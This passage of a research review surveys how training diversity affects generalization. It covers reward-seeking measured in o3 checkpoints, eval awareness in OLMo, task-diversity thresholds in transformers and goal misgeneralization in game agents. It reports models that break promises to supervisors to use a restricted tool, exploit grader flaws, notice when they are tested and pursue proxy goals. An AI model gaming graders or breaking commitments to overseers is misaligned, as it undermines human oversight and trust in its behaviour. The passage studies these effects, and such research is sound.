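A separate framework from the University of Cambridge shows what this kind of accounting looks like in symbols. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an equation for the change in a trait's average level T after one training step:

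ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly a response shows the trait, and ω is the response's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The first term, the covariance, measures how far the step shifts probability towards responses with the trait. If 10% of responses show the trait and the step makes each of them 20% more likely, the covariance is 0.02 and the trait's frequency rises to 12%. The second term covers changes in the value of s for a given response, and is zero if s depends only on the response's text. Evolutionary biologists call the full equation the Price equation.

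Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. When at least half were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the final test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes.

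This training was extremely narrow, yet it amplified a habit that it did not directly reward. The habit spread because it was correlated with correct answers, which does not require diverse training data. The equation's accuracy does not show that it can predict changes in advance, because computing ω requires the model's probabilities both before and after each step. To forecast the effect of adding environments, researchers would also need to know how the new environments will change ω.

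### Reward-seeking in large training runs

The main evidence from a leading company's model comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which examines checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run that made OpenAI's o3 more capable. These checkpoints had no safety training.

Reward-seeking is hard to observe because following the grader usually leads to the same behaviour as following the developer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, to give them opposite beliefs. For example, one copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is the rate at which the first copy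 writes comprehensions minus the rate at which the second does. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour.

Two copies are necessary because testing a single belief would prove little. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the study, that a model might write more comprehensions just because it had been trained on so much text about them, or because it inferred that users wanted them too.

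Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap grew from early to late checkpoints, though the amount varied by evaluation. The gap changed much less when the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

A test of honesty gave a more worrying result. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to complete its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

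Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in their grading. One of these, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is good evidence that the gap reflects a real difference between models. But a model can also exploit graders through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about reward.

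The study measured an increase over one run. Højmark and colleagues attribute the increase, in terms close to the toy model's, to the discovery of a general strategy that scores well in many environments, and they expect further training to strengthen it. But they did not compare a varied run with a narrow one, so more training of any kind might have had the same effect.

They also point out that developers usually correct a wrong goal by broadening the training. If an agent has learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, developers can put coins elsewhere. This may not work on a reward-seeker, which scores well wherever it correctly predicts the grader. Broader training corrects many wrong goals but, if the toy model is right, encourages reward-seeking, so developers could face a difficult choice.

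The trend may not be general either. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so the result doesn't refute the o3 finding, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

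In the same family of models, reinforcement learning did increase how often a model's output included the statement that it might be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three additional weeks of reinforcement learning, and the output of the version with more training included this roughly twice as often. A model that detects a test does not necessarily act on what the grader rewards, but it would need to detect the test to do so, among other things.

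None of these experiments varied the number of environments, which a test of the diversity argument requires. *Physics of RL* proposes an experiment that does. Researchers would first fine-tune a language model to reason about reward fairly often, and build environments in which doing so gives a known advantage. They would then train copies of the model on single environments and on larger sets, and check whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting frequency when the set is larger.

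## Experiments with transformers: how many training tasks before a general method appears

Researchers have trained the same kind of small transformer on more and more tasks and recorded when its behaviour changes. The reinforcement-learning studies lack this comparison, but these transformers only make predictions. Each experiment uses only one kind of task, so domain breadth stays at its minimum while instance variation grows.

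The experiments depend on in-context learning, in which a trained network solves a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model can translate English into Italian after reading a few sample translations, even if nobody trained it specifically for that (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025, *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*). A network can either recognize which of its training tasks the examples came from and recall the answer, or apply a method that works for any task of that kind.

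### The regression experiment

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression, the problem of estimating a linear relationship from noisy data. Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. To produce a data point, the researchers drew an input x of eight random numbers, multiplied each by the matching entry of w, and added up the products. They then added noise with variance 0.25 to get the target y. The network reads up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task and predicts each y from the pairs before it.

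Before training, the researchers drew M tasks at random and trained the network only on those. Every sequence had fresh inputs and noise, so the network could memorize the M hidden lists but not whole sequences. The main model had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences. The researchers then tested it on the M training tasks and on newly drawn ones.

Regression suits this purpose because the best possible predictor has a known formula in both cases. If w must be one of the M training tasks, the best estimate is an average of those tasks, weighted by how well each fits the examples so far:

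ŵ = Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>, with p<sub>i</sub> proportional to exp(−E<sub>i</sub>/2σ²)

Here E<sub>i</sub> is the total squared error that task i makes on the examples, σ² is the noise variance, and the weights p<sub>i</sub> add up to one. This is the memorizing predictor. If w could be any list drawn from the same normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression:

ŵ = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup>X<sup>T</sup>y

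The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is ordinary least squares with the weights shrunk slightly towards zero. It does not depend on the training tasks, so it is the general predictor here.

A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose training included only two tasks, with slopes 1 and −1, and the network is then given two noiseless examples from a new task with slope 2: (1, 2) and (2, 4). The slope of 1 has a total squared error of 5 and the slope of −1 has 45, so the memorizing predictor puts almost all its weight on the slope of 1. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 10/5.25, or about 1.90.

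| Hidden slope | True value at x = 3 | Memorizing predictor | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (training task) | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| 2 (new task) | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

More examples would bring ridge regression closer to 6, while the memorizing predictor would stay at 3. But the memorizing predictor is more accurate on the training task, and training rewards accuracy only on training tasks. If training had included slopes from −3 to 3 in steps of 0.1, the two predictors would give nearly the same answers. Covering an eight-dimensional space that densely takes a great many tasks.

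With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor, doing about as well as possible on those tasks and poorly on new ones. Above 64, its behaviour began to move towards ridge regression, and the task diversity threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training longer, or on larger batches, without adding tasks. The extra training made the network more like the memorizing predictor below the threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though the memorizing predictor would have scored better in training there too.

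To test whether the network was still memorizing, only less precisely, the researchers blurred each stored task in the memorizing predictor. The transformer still did better on new tasks, even when they used the amount of blur that worked best on those tasks.

For task restriction, the range between 64 and 16,384 training tasks matters as much as the threshold. With 1,024 tasks, well below the threshold, the transformer already outperformed the memorizing predictor on new tasks halfway between two training tasks, but still did worse than ridge regression. A developer who wants no general method at all would therefore have to stay far below the published threshold.

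### A race between two methods

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that their network switched from memorization to a general method because of how fast it learned each one, not because it ran out of room to store tasks. They generated K random items, each labelled plus or minus. The network saw 100 labelled items, then one of them again without its label, and had to supply the label. It could recall the label from training, or it could find the earlier copy in the sequence and read the label there, which is the only method that works for new items.

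The one-layer transformer memorized labels when trained on fewer than roughly 10,000 items and learned to copy when trained on more. It never did both. Nguyen and Reddy then trained the memorizing part of the network alone on between 500 and 50,000 items. It could memorize every set, but the time it took grew in proportion to K<sup>0.7</sup>, where K is the number of items, so ten times as many items took about five times as long. The time needed to learn copying does not depend on K. Whichever method succeeds first removes most of the error, which leaves little for the other to learn from.

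The theory predicts that the threshold rises with sequence length to the power 1.43, because copying takes longer to discover in longer sequences. The measured power was 1.41, a match that would be hard to get by accident. At that power, doubling the length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

Near the threshold, the result depends on chance. In about 250 runs that differed only in their random starting weights, some networks learned to copy fairly early and others never did, with few cases in between. A developer who found that one network memorized such data could not assume that a second would do the same.

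The threshold also depends on details unrelated to breadth. When every sequence contained equal numbers of plus and minus labels, the threshold rose greatly and many runs never learned to copy. In ordinary sequences, the correct label is slightly more likely to be the one that appears more often, and this small clue starts the copying mechanism.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that capacity also matters, at a second and much higher threshold. Their tasks were ten-state Markov chains, systems that move randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A two-layer transformer read a sequence from one chain and predicted the next state. The general method is to look at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence. The memorizing method is to identify the chain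 and recall its table of probabilities.

The network found the general method before memorizing when it was trained on more than about 94 chains. With fewer, it memorized the chains and never found the full general method. This lower threshold seemed to depend on whether the network learned the general method faster than it memorized. Slowing down learning in the general circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the network which chain it was reading, which made memorizing easier, raised it about tenfold.

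Gibson and colleagues estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains, the network never goes back to memorizing, however long it trains. They extrapolated this figure from shorter runs, and a separate estimate gave about 5,000. Capacity does appear to set this threshold. In a stripped-down version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold.

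### Whether longer training restores memorization

With between 94 and 7,000 training chains, the general method appeared and then faded. The network's predictions for new chains became good, then got worse with further training as it memorized the training chains. The time before memorization took over grew steeply with the number of training chains, K, approximately as 1/(7,000 − K)². By that formula, it is 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000.

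Developers often stop training early because a network that trains too long on limited data fits the data's peculiarities and does worse on new cases. A developer who restricts the training tasks to discourage general methods wants the network to learn those peculiarities. Stopping early could leave the network with a general method that further training on the same tasks would have replaced.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in three kinds of task: linear regression, a labelling task similar to Nguyen and Reddy's, and predicting the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. They explain it as a trade-off between fit and complexity. The balance between the two predictors after t training steps is

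η = γt<sup>1−α</sup>ΔL − ΔC

where ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training error is, and ΔC is how much more complex that predictor is. The constants α and γ depend on the network and the task. When η is negative, the network behaves mostly like the general predictor, and when η is positive, mostly like the memorizing one.

To measure complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor with standard software and used the size of the smallest file. The memorizing predictor's file has to include all the training tasks, so ΔC grows with their number. The 2019 compression argument used the same reasoning, but here it can be tested. The researchers fitted α, γ and a third constant that adjusts the complexity penalty, then compared the formula's predictions with those of real transformers. In linear regression, the formula accounted for 97%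 of the variation on average, across networks and settings that included some not used for fitting.

Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the general method comes first. The fit term grows with t, and the two balance when

t* = (ΔC/γΔL)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the training needed to restore memorization. More tasks also reduce ΔL, because a dense enough set of stored tasks gives nearly the same answers as the general method. The required training can therefore become impractically long, or infinite.

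Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, longer training only strengthens the general method. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the transformer moved closer to ridge regression throughout 100,000 steps, but it approached the memorizing predictor faster. They infer that the general method would eventually fade there too. Raventós and colleagues had trained a smaller model for two million steps without seeing a reversal above its threshold. The two sets of measurements are compatible, since a network can move closer to both predictors at once, and the remaining disagreement is about longer training runs than anyone has done.

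A theory of the process by Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, supports the view that memorization returns if the network is large enough and has enough data. Their artificial documents each have one of a fixed set of topics, and a topic is a list of word probabilities. A general predictor counts the words so far and adds one to each count. A specialised predictor identifies the topic and uses its stored probabilities. The data needed to learn the general predictor doesn't depend on the number of topics, but the specialised one needs more training words than there are probabilities to learn. The theory gives its remaining excess error as

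(topics × vocabulary size) / (2 × training words)

With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, reducing this error to 0.01 takes about 819,000 words, or 6,400 documents of 128 words each. Doubling the number of topics would double the data needed. Small transformers closely matched these calculations, which used no constants fitted to the results. As the transformers specialised, their predictions on new topics got worse.

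This theory assumes a network that can represent every topic, so it doesn't contradict the capacity limit that Gibson and colleagues estimated. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) likewise finds that error on new tasks rises during training when there are few training tasks, and falls steadily when there are many. Training longer on narrow data can therefore restore memorization, but mainly when there are few training tasks.

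### What the thresholds mean for a designer

The thresholds are low compared with the variety in most real training data. A chess network can be trained on trillions of different games, while even the highest threshold in the original regression experiment was about 65,000 tasks. But the figures can't serve as limits for a product, because the tasks in these experiments are tiny (eight numbers or a ten-by-ten table) and, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to count the "tasks" in a collection of ordinary text.

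Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold for regression roughly doubled each time the dimension doubled, from about 16,000 tasks in 8 dimensions to 33,000 in 16 and 66,000 in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space densely grows exponentially with the dimension. If the linear trend in the threshold continued to 1,000 dimensions, which is far outside the tested range, about two million tasks would be enough for a general method. A developer who made each task more complicated could then train on somewhat more tasks without a general method appearing, but still far too few to sample the possibilities densely.

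Larger networks memorize more easily, at least up to a point. A four-layer version of the regression model had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, about an eighth of the eight-layer model's, although widening the eight-layer model further did not change its threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorized more. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold. A developer who chose a small, heavily regularized network because it seemed safer could therefore get a general method from fewer training tasks.

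Lu and colleagues mathematically analysed an extreme case, a simplified attention mechanism with no other layers. The number of training tasks it needs before it generalizes approaches one per dimension as the dimension becomes large. Cagnetta and Christensen point out that this simplified network can't represent the memorizing predictor exactly, which is partly why it generalizes after so few tasks.

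Results for curved relationships show how much architecture matters when the number of tasks stays the same. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026) used tasks in which the target is a fixed curved function of the input's position along one hidden direction. They compared two simple attention networks. The "kernel learner" expands each input into a large fixed set of features before attention, while the "feature learner" applies attention to the raw input and learns the curve afterwards. Both trained on 1.2 million sequences from only 24 tasks, with 32-dimensional inputs. Always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

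| | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kernel learner | 0.037 | 0.657 |
| Feature learner | 0.046 | 0.354 |

Both networks performed much worse on new tasks than on their training tasks, and the theory predicts that unlimited data from the same 24 tasks would hardly help. But the feature learner still had considerable ability on new tasks, so in this setting 24 tasks were too many to confine it to what it had seen. This is likely because 24 random directions span three quarters of a 32-dimensional space, so most new directions lie largely within that span.

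The number of training tasks may be the wrong measure. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) define diversity by the low-dimensional subspaces that the tasks occupy. They show that networks trained on a diverse set of subspaces can succeed on tasks that had zero probability during training. A network trained on thousands of near-identical tasks might therefore generalize less than one trained on a few very different tasks.

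### Whether the general method is search

These results bear on mesa-optimizers only if the general method involves search. In several of these experiments it clearly doesn't, since counting words and adding one is a fixed rule, and so is copying a label from earlier in the sequence. Ridge regression is less clear. Its answer minimizes an objective, the squared error plus a small penalty, but a network could calculate that answer directly from the formula without comparing alternatives.

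von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, argue that trained transformers do contain an optimizer, and they took the term "mesa-optimizer" from Hubinger and colleagues. They trained transformers to predict the next observation of simulated systems that change over time. Their hypothesis is that the network builds a small linear model, Φ, of the sequence it is reading and improves it by gradient descent on

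L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s<sub>k+1</sub> − Φs<sub>k</sub>‖²

where s<sub>k</sub> is the k-th observation. The model Φ exists only in the network's temporary activity, so none of the network's weights change. The authors proved that one layer of simplified attention can carry out one such step if it has suitable weights and each position in the sequence also holds the previous observation.

In trained networks, the first layer learned to bring neighbouring observations together. A linear readout of its output recovered the previous observation almost perfectly. This fits the hypothesis, but other methods need the same step. The general circuit in the Markov-chain experiment also starts by copying the previous state into the current position, and after that it only looks up matches.

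Other theorists have found limits to the claim. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training a one-layer linear transformer produces an optimizer of this kind if a certain condition holds. Otherwise, the trained network does not in general perform ordinary gradient descent. Raventós and colleagues wrote that more experiments were needed to establish whether trained transformers match the proposed constructions, and Lu and colleagues saw no clear consensus on which algorithm full transformers use for regression.

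If von Oswald and colleagues are right, the internal process could reasonably be called a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer when it trains a network, and it would be odd to exclude it when it runs inside one. But whatever data it receives, its objective is to fit the current sequence. Because it can't be given a different goal, it lacks the retargetability that johnswentworth considers central to general-purpose search.

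The memorizing predictor resembles search more than the ridge formula does, because it holds M candidate tasks, scores each against the examples and favours the best. Gibson and colleagues found that their memorizing circuit works more compactly. It averages evidence from the sequence into a single internal vector that identifies the chain, and when they replaced that vector with one from another chain, the network predicted according to the other chain's probabilities. Under either mechanism, crossing the task diversity threshold does not in itself turn a network that doesn't search into one that does. The threshold marks where a learned procedure starts to work beyond its training tasks. General-purpose search would also have to work beyond them, but many harmless rules do too. Experiments that vary the number of game levels come closer to the original concern, because networks that play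 games have to choose actions as well as make predictions.

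## Experiments with game levels: memorized play, general play and wrong goals

Researchers can use games to test how instance variation affects agents that choose actions. They can train one copy of a network on a hundred levels of a game and another on ten thousand, then compare how well the two play levels that neither has seen. The rules stay the same, and domain breadth is fixed at one game.

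### Memorized sequences of actions

The extreme case of narrow training data is a game that never changes. The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games for comparing learning methods, originally came close to this. Nearly every game was deterministic, meaning it started in the same state and a given sequence of actions always had the same result. An agent could score well by repeating a good sequence without looking at the screen.

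In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2017) compared DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen, with a program called the Brute. Roughly, the Brute records every sequence of play it has tried, repeats the best one, and occasionally takes a random action in case that leads to a higher score. The researchers then added "sticky actions", a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

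| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

The Brute beat DQN in two of the five games, and in an earlier comparison it had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. With sticky actions, it lost most of its score in every game, while DQN's scores changed little.

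The Brute is a table of past play, so its scores prove only that these games can reward memorization, not that gradient descent would produce it. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with computer-generated levels, and used it to run a similar test on neural networks. In one experiment, the agents always played the same levels in the same order and returned to the first after any failure. They became competent at the first several levels of most games, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels.

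Task restriction aims for this result, but it depends on repeating the training conditions almost exactly. Machado and colleagues point out that varying only the starting position does not stop a program like the Brute, because everything after the start remains predictable. Noise throughout the game does stop it. There is nearly always some noise outside a simulator, since wheels slip and parcels shift, so a product can rarely run on a memorized sequence. It needs some rules for reacting to what it observes, and those rules may also work in situations that did not occur in training.

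### How many levels close the gap

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many levels a network needs to train on before it plays new ones as well as familiar ones. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right without hitting an obstacle. They trained two kinds of network on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply. Every network trained for 256 million time steps. The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

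| Training levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels | Smaller network, training levels | Smaller network, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 90.0 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks did far better on those levels than on new ones. By 4,000 training levels, this gap had almost closed for the deeper network but was still nearly 12 points for the smaller one. Performance on new levels rises as the training set grows, without the sharp threshold found in some of the transformer experiments.

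Networks trained on 100 levels still solved two thirds of the new levels, though part of this is luck. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that researchers should compare such scores with those of an agent that presses buttons at random. On the easy setting of the Procgen version of CoinRun, random play earned 3.28 points on average. The coin is worth 10 points, so random play reached it about a third of the time. If the original game was similar, the networks had learned something general, but less than their scores suggest.

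The number of training levels needed to close the gap between performance on training levels and new ones varies greatly between games. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on random mazes, showing them only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around them. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap did not fall below one percentage point until the agents had 64,000 training mazes. In the Procgen games, closing the gap took up to 10,000 levels.

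Keshari trained agents on 200 levels each of eight Procgen games. In Heist, a maze game with keys and locks, the agents did no better than random play on new levels. Longer training raised their score on the training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54 for random play, but didn't improve their play on new ones. In Fruitbot, the agents scored 22.9 on new levels, compared with −2.7 for random play. A developer therefore can't assume that a number of levels that produced memorization in one game will do so in another.

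It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has learned anything general. The network gives each action a probability, and the agent can either sample an action from these probabilities or always take the most likely one. In Miner, another Procgen game, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. A developer who tested only the most likely actions would conclude that narrow training had prevented general play, although the same weights could play new levels fairly well with sampling.

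Changes to training also affect the gap between performance on training levels and new ones, even when the number of levels stays the same. With 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues narrowed it with several standard techniques, including penalizing large weights and covering parts of the screen with random patches of colour. Adding randomness to the agent's actions improved performance on new levels more than any of these. Noise in a real workplace might have a similar effect, so a robot trained there on a few tasks could learn more general behaviour than it would in a clean simulator.

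### Sokoban and the small training set

CoinRun mainly requires quick reactions, which a network can provide without search. Sokoban is a better test of the 2019 argument because planning ahead helps. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks with no built-in search on sets of 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 Sokoban levels. Every level had four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. Their main network eventually solved 99% of unseen levels of ordinary difficulty. When they trained it on 10,000 levels, its solve rate on new levels was only 6.5 percentage points below its rate on the training levels.

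This counts against a simple version of task restriction. A training set with one game, one grid size, a fixed number of boxes and 10,000 levels is narrow by most standards, yet the network learned a method that worked nearly as well on new puzzles. A developer of a useful product would struggle to keep the number of distinct situations below 10,000.

A smaller network trained on the same 10,000 levels had a gap of 33.5 points. It had only about 15% fewer weights but did roughly a third of the computation. This result is consistent with Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that limiting a network's computation at run time would discourage search. However, Guez and colleagues changed both the number of layers and the number of times the network repeated its calculation, so the cause is uncertain. The regression experiments showed the opposite effect, with deeper transformers needing more tasks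 before they stopped memorizing. Making a network larger could therefore help task restriction or undermine it, depending on the task and the architecture.

With 1,000 levels, the networks did worse even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues believe this is because a large set contains enough easy levels for an agent to work up to the hard ones. With few levels, an agent may never solve some of them, and it can't memorize solutions it hasn't found. Restricting the tasks made memorizing easier in the transformer experiments, but in Sokoban it could leave an agent with neither a good memory of its training levels nor a good general method.

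Two further tests suggest that the networks were doing something like planning. Giving them up to ten extra steps of computation before their first move raised their success on harder levels by about 5%, which would be odd if they were replaying memorized solutions. The main network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Both tests measure only behaviour, but researchers who later inspected networks of this design found plans inside them.

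### Recent work on the number of environments

The effect of a small training set also seems to depend on the kind of agent. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) compared agents trained on between one and 100 tasks, and on an unlimited supply. With 50 tasks, an agent without a planner appeared to memorize, while agents with built-in planning generalized better. A developer who adds a planner to improve performance may therefore lose much of the confinement that a small training set would otherwise provide.

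The training method matters too. *Latent learning* (2025) reports that, in a grid navigation task, cutting the number of training maps from 3,072 to 100 made reinforcement-learning agents much worse at using information they had encountered but not needed during training. Agents trained to imitate an expert could still use such information with 100 maps. The reason is unclear, but a number of maps that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

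For language models, researchers now mostly increase the variety of reinforcement learning. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two common ways to do this, adding more problems and adding more environments in which a model can act. Studies of these approaches vary the range of domains as well as the instances within them, and adding environments often improves results only slightly.

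In *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model averaged 49.2 on a set of benchmarks before training on the environments, 50.2 after training on 50 of them, and 50.4 after training on 300. Combining the environments into longer, composite tasks raised the score more, to 50.8 with 50 environments and 51.9 with 300. The composite tasks used the same environments, so the number of environments doesn't capture this difference. In *Forge* (2026), a model trained on ten tasks scored 53.6 on unfamiliar problems, compared with 53.0 for one trained on three, even though the ten-task model had less than a third as much data per task.

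Other properties of the environments may matter more than their number. Researchers at Meta report in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) that language-model agents transferred better to new domains when their training environments had more information to process and required more complicated plans. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that some environments produced poor transfer whether a model trained on them alone or together with another environment. These results are consistent with the single-maze argument that one task can favour a general method if it is complicated enough.

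The small gains are weak evidence about narrow training from scratch, because these models had already learned a great deal from broad pretraining before they were trained on the 50 environments.

### The coin at the end of the level

The main safety objection to task restriction is that narrow training can leave the agent's goal undetermined. The fewer situations the agent sees in training, the more goals fit all of them equally well.

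In the original CoinRun, the coin was always at the far right, so a network could solve 98% of new levels by running right and avoiding obstacles, whether or not the coin affected its choices. To find out whether agents were pursuing the coin, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained them on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged enemies and crossed gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

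The agents sometimes collected the coin because it was in their way. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent that ignored it. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable to check whether their agent was heading for it or simply moving right. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

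They then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Changing just 2% of the levels, about 2,000 of the 100,000, sharply reduced goal misgeneralization, and changing more reduced it further. The first agents had trained on just as many levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the variety in layout did not teach them to pursue the coin itself.

The 2% figure doesn't apply to every game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that the CoinRun experiment tested no share between zero and 2%. They trained agents in three maze games and varied the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from a proxy, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually was. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in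 the third.

They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. Suppose an agent's total reward on each level lies between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the training levels separate the two goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best average, and α is no larger than ε, it may accept this one. If one level in a thousand separates the goals, the wrong goal lowers the average reward by at most 0.001, which could easily go undetected in training.

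Their remedy is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that its reward is far below what it could have earned. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on levels where the right goal calls for different behavior. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every version of this method worked when 1% of levels were of this kind. The strongest version, which edited levels and was given the best achievable reward for each, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The best achievable reward is usually unknown outside toy games, and in the most complicated of the three games, a version that had to estimate it did worse than ordinary training.

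Missing variety can also be hard to recognize. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which were useful only against monsters. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of each episode. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training with 100-step episodes solved the problem. A designer who shortened the episodes to simplify the task would have removed the only situations that distinguished the intended goal from one that also valued shields.

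In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in a new maze every time, then offered them pairs of other objects. The agents showed fairly consistent preferences they had not been trained to have, with shape usually mattering more than colour. A single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. When some agents then trained on a second object, preferences from the first stage persisted, so a later round of narrow training may not erase an earlier wrong goal.

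### Whether an incompetent agent is safer

A defender of task restriction can reply that a wrong goal matters less in an agent that can't pursue it. Langosco and colleagues' account supports this. The first of their two conditions for goal misgeneralization is training varied enough to produce robust capabilities. Without that variety, they expect agents to memorize action sequences that fail when anything changes.

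Shah and colleagues compare two kinds of failure in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it through the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made the result considerably worse.

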